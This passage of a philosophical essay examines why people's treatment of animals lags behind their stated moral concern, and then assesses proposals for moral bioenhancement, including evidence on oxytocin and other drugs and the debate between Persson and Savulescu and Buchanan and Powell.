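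Shelly Kagan rejects equal weight in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He thinks that a being's moral status depends on its mental capacities, and that the same pain counts for more in a being of higher status. One of his arguments starts from the idea, which many people accept, that fairness gives some priority to those who are worse off. A mouse's life contains far less good than a human life, even when it goes well for a mouse. If mice and people had equal claims, fairness would require us to transfer resources to mice on an enormous scale, which Kagan finds absurd. A defender of equal weight can avoid this conclusion by giving no priority to the worse off, or by comparing each animal's life only with how well its own kind can live.

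Kagan's own view has the awkward consequence that human beings with fewer mental capacities matter less than others. He replies that it also matters what a being could have been. A child with severe brain damage could have been a person in the full sense, while a mouse could not. Critics doubt that a lost possibility can make a pain somebody feels now matter more.

The two views differ in practice only in some cases. Suppose that caging a hen causes her 100 units of suffering and saves people 15, and that caging her is wrong if her suffering, multiplied by its moral weight, exceeds what people are saved. With Singer's weight of 1, her suffering counts as 100, so the cage is wrong. With a weight of 0.1 (an illustration, not Kagan's own figure), it counts as 10, so the cage is permissible. If the cage saves people only 5, it is wrong at either weight. Kagan himself calls our actual treatment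 of animals a moral horror, because the harm is huge and most of the benefits are small. So people who give animals' suffering less weight can still have strong reasons to stop buying factory-farmed meat, and animals' lower status alone does not excuse the gap between what people say and what they eat.

### Recognition too shallow to outweigh the cost

One explanation of the gap is that people sincerely want animals to suffer less but do not want it very much. This supports the version of the recognition account that concerns depth, because people include animals in the moral circle but still give them too little weight. The explanation also fits the low scores for chickens and fish, and the laws, which mostly forbid kinds of cruelty that few voters would mind losing.

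A good test is to increase the weight people give to animals while leaving prices and habits alone. Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Singer (2020) did roughly this with 1,332 students at a Californian university. Some classes discussed the ethics of eating meat and others discussed giving to charity. Afterwards, 43% of the students in the meat classes agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, compared with 29% of the others. The share of their campus meals containing meat fell from 52% to 45%, but did not change for the other students. Argument therefore changed what some students ate as well as what they said, though some had also watched a video about factory farms, and most continued to buy meat.

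People also behave differently as voters and as shoppers. In 2008, 63% of Californian voters supported a ban on cages too small for hens to turn around in, when cage-free eggs made up less than a tenth of sales. These choices can be consistent, because a shopper who pays more for eggs helps a few hens at most, whereas a law helps millions and makes everyone else pay too. Some people may therefore care enough about hens to support a law but still buy the cheaper eggs while they remain on sale.

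### Weak will and looking away

Most people dislike hurting animals but eat them anyway, which psychologists call the *meat paradox*. Some people fail to do what they think is right. In a large American survey that Faunalytics published in 2014, about five out of six people who had ever given up meat had gone back to it, and 37% of those were interested in trying again. Their cases support the character account, because weak will is a fault of acquired character. They do not lack recognition, though many had given up meat for their health and not for the animals.

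Other people keep their habits by changing what they believe about animals. In an experiment by Steve Loughnan and colleagues (2010), students ate either dried beef or cashew nuts and then answered seemingly unrelated questions. Those who had eaten beef felt less obligation to animals in general and gave a cow a lower moral status. In 2012 Brock Bastian, Loughnan and others found that students who expected to eat meat in a few minutes attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from than students who expected to eat fruit. *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* (2019) mentions a similar pattern outside the laboratory, in which people give pigs less moral value than warthogs.

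These studies were small and the participants were students. The effect also may not always come from guilt. Boyka Bratanova and colleagues (2011) found that people thought a certain tree kangaroo was less able to suffer after being told that villagers in Papua New Guinea eat it. These people had never eaten a tree kangaroo, so they had nothing to excuse. They may have learned from their culture to see food animals as a lower category, which would be a failure of recognition without any motive.

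People show avoidance more clearly when they refuse a chance to find out how animals are treated. The economist Bailey Norwood and colleagues offered Americans a choice between seeing how farmers house pregnant pigs and looking at a blank screen, and about a third chose the blank screen. Moody-Adams calls this affected ignorance. As with the slaveholders, it is a failure of both character and recognition, because people who thought pigs didn't matter at all would have no reason to look away.

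### Industrial supply

The circumstances account attributes the gap to how meat reaches the shop. Green Queen reports an estimate that about 74% of farmed land animals live on factory farms. Most people never go inside one, and several American states have passed laws against secretly filming there. Jonas Kunst and Sigrid Hohle (2016) found that people were less willing to eat a roast pig when the picture showed its head, and less willing to order "cow" and "pig" than "beef" and "pork".

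Concealment cannot be the whole explanation, because country people once killed their own pigs at home and ate them happily. Familiarity may even harden people. When Kunst and a colleague later repeated the test with the roast pig, the head put off Americans more than Ecuadorians, who see whole carcasses more often. This bears on whether people care less about farm animals as fewer people live on farms, a question Aaron Gertler (2019) raises in *The Narrowing Circle (Gwern)*. People may care more when they no longer see slaughter, but have fewer occasions to act on that concern.

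Industry has probably had a greater effect through price. Chicken was once a luxury, and intensive farming made it one of the cheapest meats. The OECD's *Meat*, a forecast for 2026 to 2035, still lists relative price as a key reason why people choose one meat over another. It forecasts that meat consumption per person will keep growing, mainly in middle-income countries, though less than half as fast as in the previous decade, and that concern for animal welfare will help slow growth in rich countries. Price and income explain the long rise in slaughter better than a change in character does, since nothing suggests that people became crueller after 1961. So few people resisted when meat became cheap because they had only a shallow recognition that animals matter.

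But even if substitutes cost the same as beef, taste, habit and distrust of new foods would remain obstacles. In a 2020 study by the economist Ellen Van Loo and colleagues, Americans chose between beef and several substitutes, and at equal prices 72% of those who bought anything would have bought beef.

### Whether the circle has also narrowed

The essayist Gwern, in *The Narrowing Circle*, doubts that the circle of moral concern has simply widened. He argues that people who describe moral progress count the beings that gained moral standing and forget those that lost it. Gods once owned land, received food and gifts, and influenced decisions of state. Families fed their dead, tended their graves and kept estates together for their sake. Europeans later dug up Egyptian mummies by the thousand to burn as fuel or grind into brown paint. Builders now remove sacred places that earlier generations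 would not have dared to touch. People once worshipped snakes and other animals that they later came to see as ordinary. If all these losses count, moral concern may have shifted over time with no overall direction.

The usual reply is that people stopped honouring gods because they stopped believing in them, which corrected a factual belief and left their moral concern unchanged. Gwern quotes C. S. Lewis making the same argument, that we do not burn witches because we do not think there are any, and that a man who sets no mousetraps because he believes his house has no mice deserves no credit for being humane. A reader's comment on *The Moral Circle is not a Circle* adds that people never valued gods or sacred animals mainly for their ability to feel, so no longer honouring them is little evidence about people's concern for beings that can feel.

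The reply works well for atheists, but most people still believe in a god or in spirits. Gwern observes that many believers also let building projects go ahead on sacred ground. These believers either give the sacred less weight than their ancestors did or never believed in it as firmly as they say, but they have not corrected a factual belief.

The dead are a harder case, because everyone agrees that they existed and had wishes. Someone who stops believing that the dead can be harmed has changed a belief about harm, which is partly a moral belief. Courts still enforce wills, so the dead still receive some moral concern, though less than they once did.

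Sacred animals and places may never have been inside the moral circle, in the sense of mattering in their own right. If killing a temple's snake was wrong only because it offended the god, then the circle lost the god, not the snake, when people stopped protecting the snake. Farm animals also had little moral standing to lose. Gertler thinks earlier people would have built factory farms if they had known how, since they enjoyed bear-baiting.

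Lewis's point also implies that some apparent moral progress, such as the end of witch trials, did not widen the circle of moral concern. Nor does protecting lobsters widen it, if the people who protect them would always have done so had they known that lobsters could feel pain. Britain added crabs and lobsters to its animal welfare act after scientists reviewed some 300 studies of whether such animals are sentient. The ministers who accepted that evidence may have cared about suffering animals just as much before they saw it.

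## The proposal to improve moral nature by biomedical means

The European Union's treaty calls animals sentient beings, yet farms in the Union breed and kill billions of them for food. In *Moral Hard‐Wiring and Moral Enhancement*, the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu (2017) treat this gap as typical of modern morality. They think laws and declarations have become generous but people's motives have lagged behind. They propose research into *moral bioenhancement*, the use of drugs, brain stimulation and genetic changes to strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. Such treatments would alter inborn moral nature, which probably played little part in any of the changes described so far.

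### The case for changing human nature

For most of human history, people lived in groups of at most about 150, with tools that affected only the land nearby. Savulescu and Persson (2012) argue in *Unfit for the future* that natural selection fitted our moral feelings to that life. We care about family and friends, mistrust strangers and discount the distant future. We feel responsible for harm we cause alone, but much less responsible for harm we cause with millions of others or fail to prevent.

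The next premise is that our power to harm has outgrown these feelings. Persson and Savulescu (2011), in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, add that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them, because a life depends on many conditions and removing any one of them ends it. Anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, but few drivers get the chance to save as many. With nuclear and biological weapons, a few people could now make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

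Meanwhile, they say that moral dispositions have improved little. We can still learn about ethics from the Buddha and Socrates, but the physics of their time is obsolete. The American West became orderly within a century, too fast for its people to have changed fundamentally. Apparently civilized states committed genocide in the twentieth century.

Persson and Savulescu also think the usual remedies are too slow. They argue that moral education has had "only modest success" in two thousand years because knowing what is right does not give people the motive to do it. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, replies that upbringing, education and general improvements in thinking are the only reliable methods we have. Persson and Savulescu answer that ignorance is not the problem for people who already know better, and that anti-racism is often a façade that breaks down when resources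 become scarce.

They do not expect democracy to help, since voters share the same biases. By a well-known theorem, if each voter is slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large group is almost certain to be right. With 10,000 independent voters, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each voter is right 51% of the time, but only about 2% of the time if bias lowers each voter's chance to 49%.

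The last premise is that altruism and the sense of justice have a biological basis. As evidence, Persson and Savulescu cite the similarity of identical twins in both traits and what they take to be women's greater average capacity for empathy. If so, medicine could in principle strengthen both traits. Persson and Savulescu want this done alongside education. They admit that no such treatment is close and that morally imperfect people would have to develop it.

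The claim about the past is the weakest part of the argument. Socrates is still worth reading, which tells us about the best moral thought of his age but, as Lecky warned, does not tell us how people generally behaved. Persson and Savulescu also repeat Wallace's mistake of treating acquired character as almost irrelevant. The speed at which the West became orderly is good evidence that inborn nature did not change, but the settlers' grandchildren may still have had different habits from the settlers. Europe's long fall in homicide suggests that habits of restraint can change a great deal.

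In a later paper, *The evolution of moral progress and biomedical moral enhancement*, Persson and Savulescu (2019) say they meant only that moral progress has been much smaller than technological progress. This claim is easier to accept, but it no longer implies that education has reached its limit.

The evidence from twins does not imply such a limit either, since a heritable trait can still respond to upbringing. Hermann reports Zarpentine's argument that humans evolved to develop differently in different surroundings, so changing their social setting is the most promising way to improve their conduct.

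### A premise shared with conservatives

Some conservatives also believe that evolution has left us with a narrow morality. Buchanan and Powell call them evolutionary conservatives. *Buchanan & Powell, 'The Evolution of Moral Progress'* (Brownstein and Kelly, 2019) names Francis Fukuyama and Jonathan Haidt as examples.

The usual scientific story behind this view begins about 400,000 years ago, when people started to hunt large, dangerous animals with wooden spears. If the strongest man had taken all the meat, nobody would have joined him on the next hunt, so groups that enforced fair shares did better. In many versions, groups also often fought one another, and those whose members made sacrifices for each other won. Altruism and hostility to outsiders would then have evolved together.

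Haidt concludes in *The Righteous Mind* (2012) that love within groups may be the most that people can achieve. Fukuyama argues in *Our Posthuman Future* (2002) that communism failed partly because it ignored people's natural preference for their own families and property. He thinks human rights depend on human nature, so he also wants to protect it from biotechnology. The conservatives therefore want moral ideals that suit human nature as it is, whereas Persson and Savulescu want to change human nature so that people can live up to our present ideals.

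### Abolition without new biology

Buchanan and Powell reply that people have already become more inclusive than this story implies. Many now think that cruelty to an animal wrongs the animal itself, that people's rights should not depend on their race or sex, and that every human being has claims on their own government. Countries spend large sums on severely disabled people who will never contribute to production. A prehistoric group that behaved like this would have lost out to groups that exploited the weak, so natural selection cannot have favoured such concern directly.

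Most of these changes took place within the last 250 years, in populations with much the same biology as before, so they did not require genetic change. Buchanan and Powell stress that some were expensive, above all Britain's abolition of the slave trade and slavery.

They also deny that evolved traits must be fixed, since they think hostility to outsiders evolved to depend on signs of threat. Learned habits, on the other hand, can be very hard to change.

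Their practical objection is that a treatment could avert a catastrophe only if huge numbers of people took it soon, including the citizens of dictatorships and members of terrorist groups. That would require worldwide agreement and strong enforcement, and a world capable of both could deal with climate change directly. Persson and Savulescu answer that people can prepare for their own weakness. For example, someone may know today that she will give in and fly next summer unless something strengthens her resolve. This is a fair answer for volunteers, but not for terrorists, who do not think their motives need improving.

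### Concern for those who can offer nothing

Persson and Savulescu accept that safety reduces hostility, but they deny that this explains moral concern. If two villages stop fearing each other, they may begin to trade and intermarry, and come to value each other as partners. But this gives the first village no reason to care about a beggar in the second who has nothing to sell. Buchanan and Powell themselves say that self-interest governed early attitudes to outsiders, and that altruism and exclusion seem to be "two sides of the same adaptive coin". If so, their theory seems to rule out the kind of concern it was meant to explain.

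Several other limits on concern do not depend on threats, so making everyone safe would leave them in place. Persson and Savulescu point out that favouritism towards relatives flourishes in palaces, where nobody lacks anything. People also care more about tomorrow than about the next century, and more about one child they can see than about thousands they read about in a report.

Buchanan and Powell rely here on "open-ended normativity", the human ability to examine and revise moral rules. Whole societies can use this ability when conditions are safe, and some have used it to write rules against nepotism. Persson and Savulescu see no reason why reflection should extend people's moral concern beyond useful partners. Singer's "escalator of reason" would supply one, but Buchanan and Powell's account of safety and threat does not explain why people start reasoning in this way or how far they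 continue.

Persson and Savulescu have therefore found a gap in the theory, but Buchanan and Powell have the stronger case that biology was not the barrier. Newborn babies, severely disabled people and octopuses have all gained protection, although they had nothing to offer in return. This happened without drugs, even though there is no good explanation for it.

Persson and Savulescu can still say that such concern is too shallow to produce large sacrifices. They point out that only a few rich countries meet the United Nations target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. But Britain's campaign against slavery probably cost it a larger share of its income for decades, and the British of that time had the same inborn nature as people today. So low spending on aid does not show that human generosity has reached a biological limit. However, Persson and Savulescu worry specifically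 that voters will refuse to pay, and most of the Britons who paid for the campaign had no vote.

Past success also cannot prove that people's moral concern has no limit. People might be able to care about everyone alive today but not about those who will live in five hundred years. By 2017 Persson and Savulescu called their proposal "cautious", claiming only that biomedical means are likely to be one indispensable method among several. Buchanan and Powell do not object in principle to using such means, but doubt that they will ever play a major role.

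### Institutions that need fewer good motives

Sauer thinks the dispute pays too much attention to individual psychology. He objects to Buchanan and Powell that inclusion fails when vulnerable people need it most, an objection that applies most to poor countries torn by ethnic conflict. Large, rich cities make their residents more tolerant, but a society has to settle its worst feuds before it can build such cities.

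Sauer bases his solution on a comparison with knowledge. Human brains have hardly changed in 10,000 years, yet people have flown to the moon, because science divides the work among many people and preserves the results. He thinks institutions can do the same for morality. Markets get millions of strangers to produce a pen together, and elections force politicians who want power for its own sake to serve at least some of the majority's interests.

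In terms of the first section's calculation, Sauer would lower k (what people give up by acting well) and leave c (their concern) and w (the weight they give a group) unchanged. He adds that better motives may follow, as Kant expected them to follow peace. In experiments, people from market societies tend to make fairer offers to strangers, perhaps because they are used to dealing with them.

But markets serve people who have something to sell, and elections serve people who can vote. Enslaved Africans were themselves sold in a profitable market, and hens and future generations can neither trade nor vote. Unless someone with power already cares enough to include these groups, Sauer's institutions leave them out, just as Persson and Savulescu say Buchanan and Powell's theory does.

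Still, that person may not have to care very much. Californians voted to change the law on hens' cages, even though most people's concern was too weak to change what they bought. This supports Sauer's claim that good institutions can achieve more with limited goodwill, but not the stronger claim that they need none.

Sauer's objection also partly applies to his own proposal, since fair courts and honest elections are scarce in the places with the worst conflicts. Trade is the more hopeful part, because enemies can start trading before they like or trust each other much.

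### What drugs can change

*Moral Enhancement* (Douglas 2008), one of the first papers on the subject, defines a moral enhancement as a change that can be expected to leave someone with better motives. Existing drugs can alter morally important behaviour, and the evidence is best for self-control. Paul Lichtenstein and colleagues (2012) followed more than 25,000 Swedes with attention deficit disorder and compared periods when each person was taking medication with periods when they were not. Men committed 32% fewer crimes during the treated periods, and women 41% fewer. People may be more likely to take their medication when their lives are going well, so the drugs may not explain the whole reduction.

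Other experiments come closer to measuring concern for others. In 2015 Molly Crockett and colleagues let volunteers give up money to reduce the number of painful electric shocks they or a stranger would receive. People on a placebo gave up about 35 pence per shock to spare themselves and 44 pence to spare the stranger. A single dose of citalopram, a common antidepressant, raised these amounts to about 60 and 73 pence. The drug increased people's dislike of causing pain but did not make them care more about the stranger relative to themselves.

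At least one study has tested a drug's effect on prejudice. Sylvia Terbeck, Savulescu and colleagues reported in 2012 that propranolol, a heart drug, removed implicit racial bias in a test of 36 white volunteers. The drug did not change the prejudice they openly expressed, and the study is too small to rely on until it is repeated.

Sparrow, in *Better Living Through Chemistry*, objects to calling such effects moral enhancement. If a drug improves us morally just by making us friendlier, then so do alcohol, ecstasy and marijuana. A defender could reply that a lasting change in what someone is willing to do for others is more than a pleasant mood, but none of these experiments measured such a change.

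### The rise and fall of oxytocin

The best-known candidate for a moral drug is oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and breastfeeding that also acts in the brain. Michael Kosfeld, Ernst Fehr and colleagues (2005) gave 58 men a nasal spray containing either oxytocin or a placebo before a game of trust. Each could send some or all of his money to a stranger, the experimenters tripled it, and the stranger decided how much to return. Thirteen of the 29 men on oxytocin sent everything, compared with six of the 29 on the placebo. The difference is 24 percentage points, but with so few men, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 47.

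Later studies mostly failed to replicate the result. In 2015, Gideon Nave and colleagues reviewed the attempts and found no reliable effect on average. In 2016, Anthony Lane and colleagues published their laboratory's previously unpublished results. Across eight experiments with 453 people, the average effect of oxytocin was close to zero. Carolyn Declerck, Fehr and colleagues then ran a much larger, preregistered replication with 677 people and reported in 2020 that oxytocin did not increase trust overall. They found a hint of an effect among people who were normally distrustful, but they had not set out to test for it.

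A large clinical trial was also disappointing. Linmarie Sikich and colleagues (2021) gave 290 autistic children and teenagers a daily nasal spray of oxytocin or a placebo for 24 weeks, and the two groups improved about equally in social behaviour. Researchers are still uncertain how much of the hormone reaches the brain from the nose.

Some experiments found that oxytocin helps only the ingroup. In 2010 Carsten De Dreu and colleagues divided Dutch men into small groups. Men on oxytocin gave more money to their own group than men on a placebo did, but were no more willing to pay to hurt the other group. In a further experiment, men on oxytocin were more willing to strike first when the other group could harm their fellow members. A 2011 study used stories in which killing one person would save several. Men on oxytocin were less willing to sacrifice someone with a Dutch name than someone with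 an Arab or German name, whereas men on a placebo made no clear distinction.

Buchanan and Powell use such findings to argue that moral drugs could backfire. But these studies were also small, so they call for as much caution as the early results on trust. A larger study of 480 men by Hejing Zhang, De Dreu and colleagues (2019) found that oxytocin helped groups of attackers coordinate and strike when their opponents were weak.

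Nina Marsh and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2017. Germans who already had a favourable view of refugees gave them more after taking oxytocin. Those with hostile views gave more only if they had taken oxytocin and had also learned how generous other people had been. This fits Persson and Savulescu's view that biomedical treatment "would have to go hand in hand" with reasoning against racism and sexism. But if the finding is right, oxytocin alone does not make people recognise who deserves their help.

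### When more concern makes things worse

Greater concern for others can lead to more harm if people give outsiders too little weight. Suppose that a raid would gain the raiders' own people 50 and cost the victims 100. A young man would gain nothing for himself and counts the danger to his life as a cost of 20. If he gives his own people a weight of 1 and the victims a weight of w, he joins the raid when

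c × (50 − w × 100) > 20

With c at 0.5 and w at 0.2, the left side is 15, so he stays at home. If a drug raises c to 0.8, the left side becomes 24 and he goes, because he now cares enough about his own people to risk his life for them. If w, the weight he gives the victims, also rises to 0.4, the left side falls to 8 and he stays at home. Whenever w is below 0.5, more concern makes him more likely to go.

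In the first section's example, greater concern prevented a harm that the person would have done for his own profit. But Buchanan and Powell are right that many of the worst atrocities come from conflict between groups, where people often believe they are protecting someone they love. The same drug might therefore restrain a slave trader but encourage a soldier to do harm.

Persson and Savulescu answer that many people also care too little. Arguments about who matters will not move a psychopath who has hardly any concern for anyone, and more ordinary people may differ from him only in degree. They are right in the calculation, because w makes no difference when c is zero. They also argue that empathy is partly under our control, so people can choose to imagine an outsider's pain. They add that altruism can survive without conflict, though conflict may have been necessary for it to evolve.

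Surveys suggest that whom people empathize with matters more than how much empathy they feel. In 2017 Emile Bruneau, Mina Cikara and Rebecca Saxe studied Americans' attitudes to Arabs, Hungarians' to refugees and Greeks' to Germans. People who felt more empathy for the outsiders were more willing to help them and less willing to see them harmed. Those who felt more empathy for their own group were less willing to help the outsiders and more accepting of harm to them. Both patterns remained after controlling for people's general level of empathy. These are correlations, but they suggest that a drug that increased empathy equally for both groups might help outsiders little. Persson and Savulescu do not expect oxytocin to even out people's concern for those near to them and those far away, and they concede that no treatment in prospect would do so.
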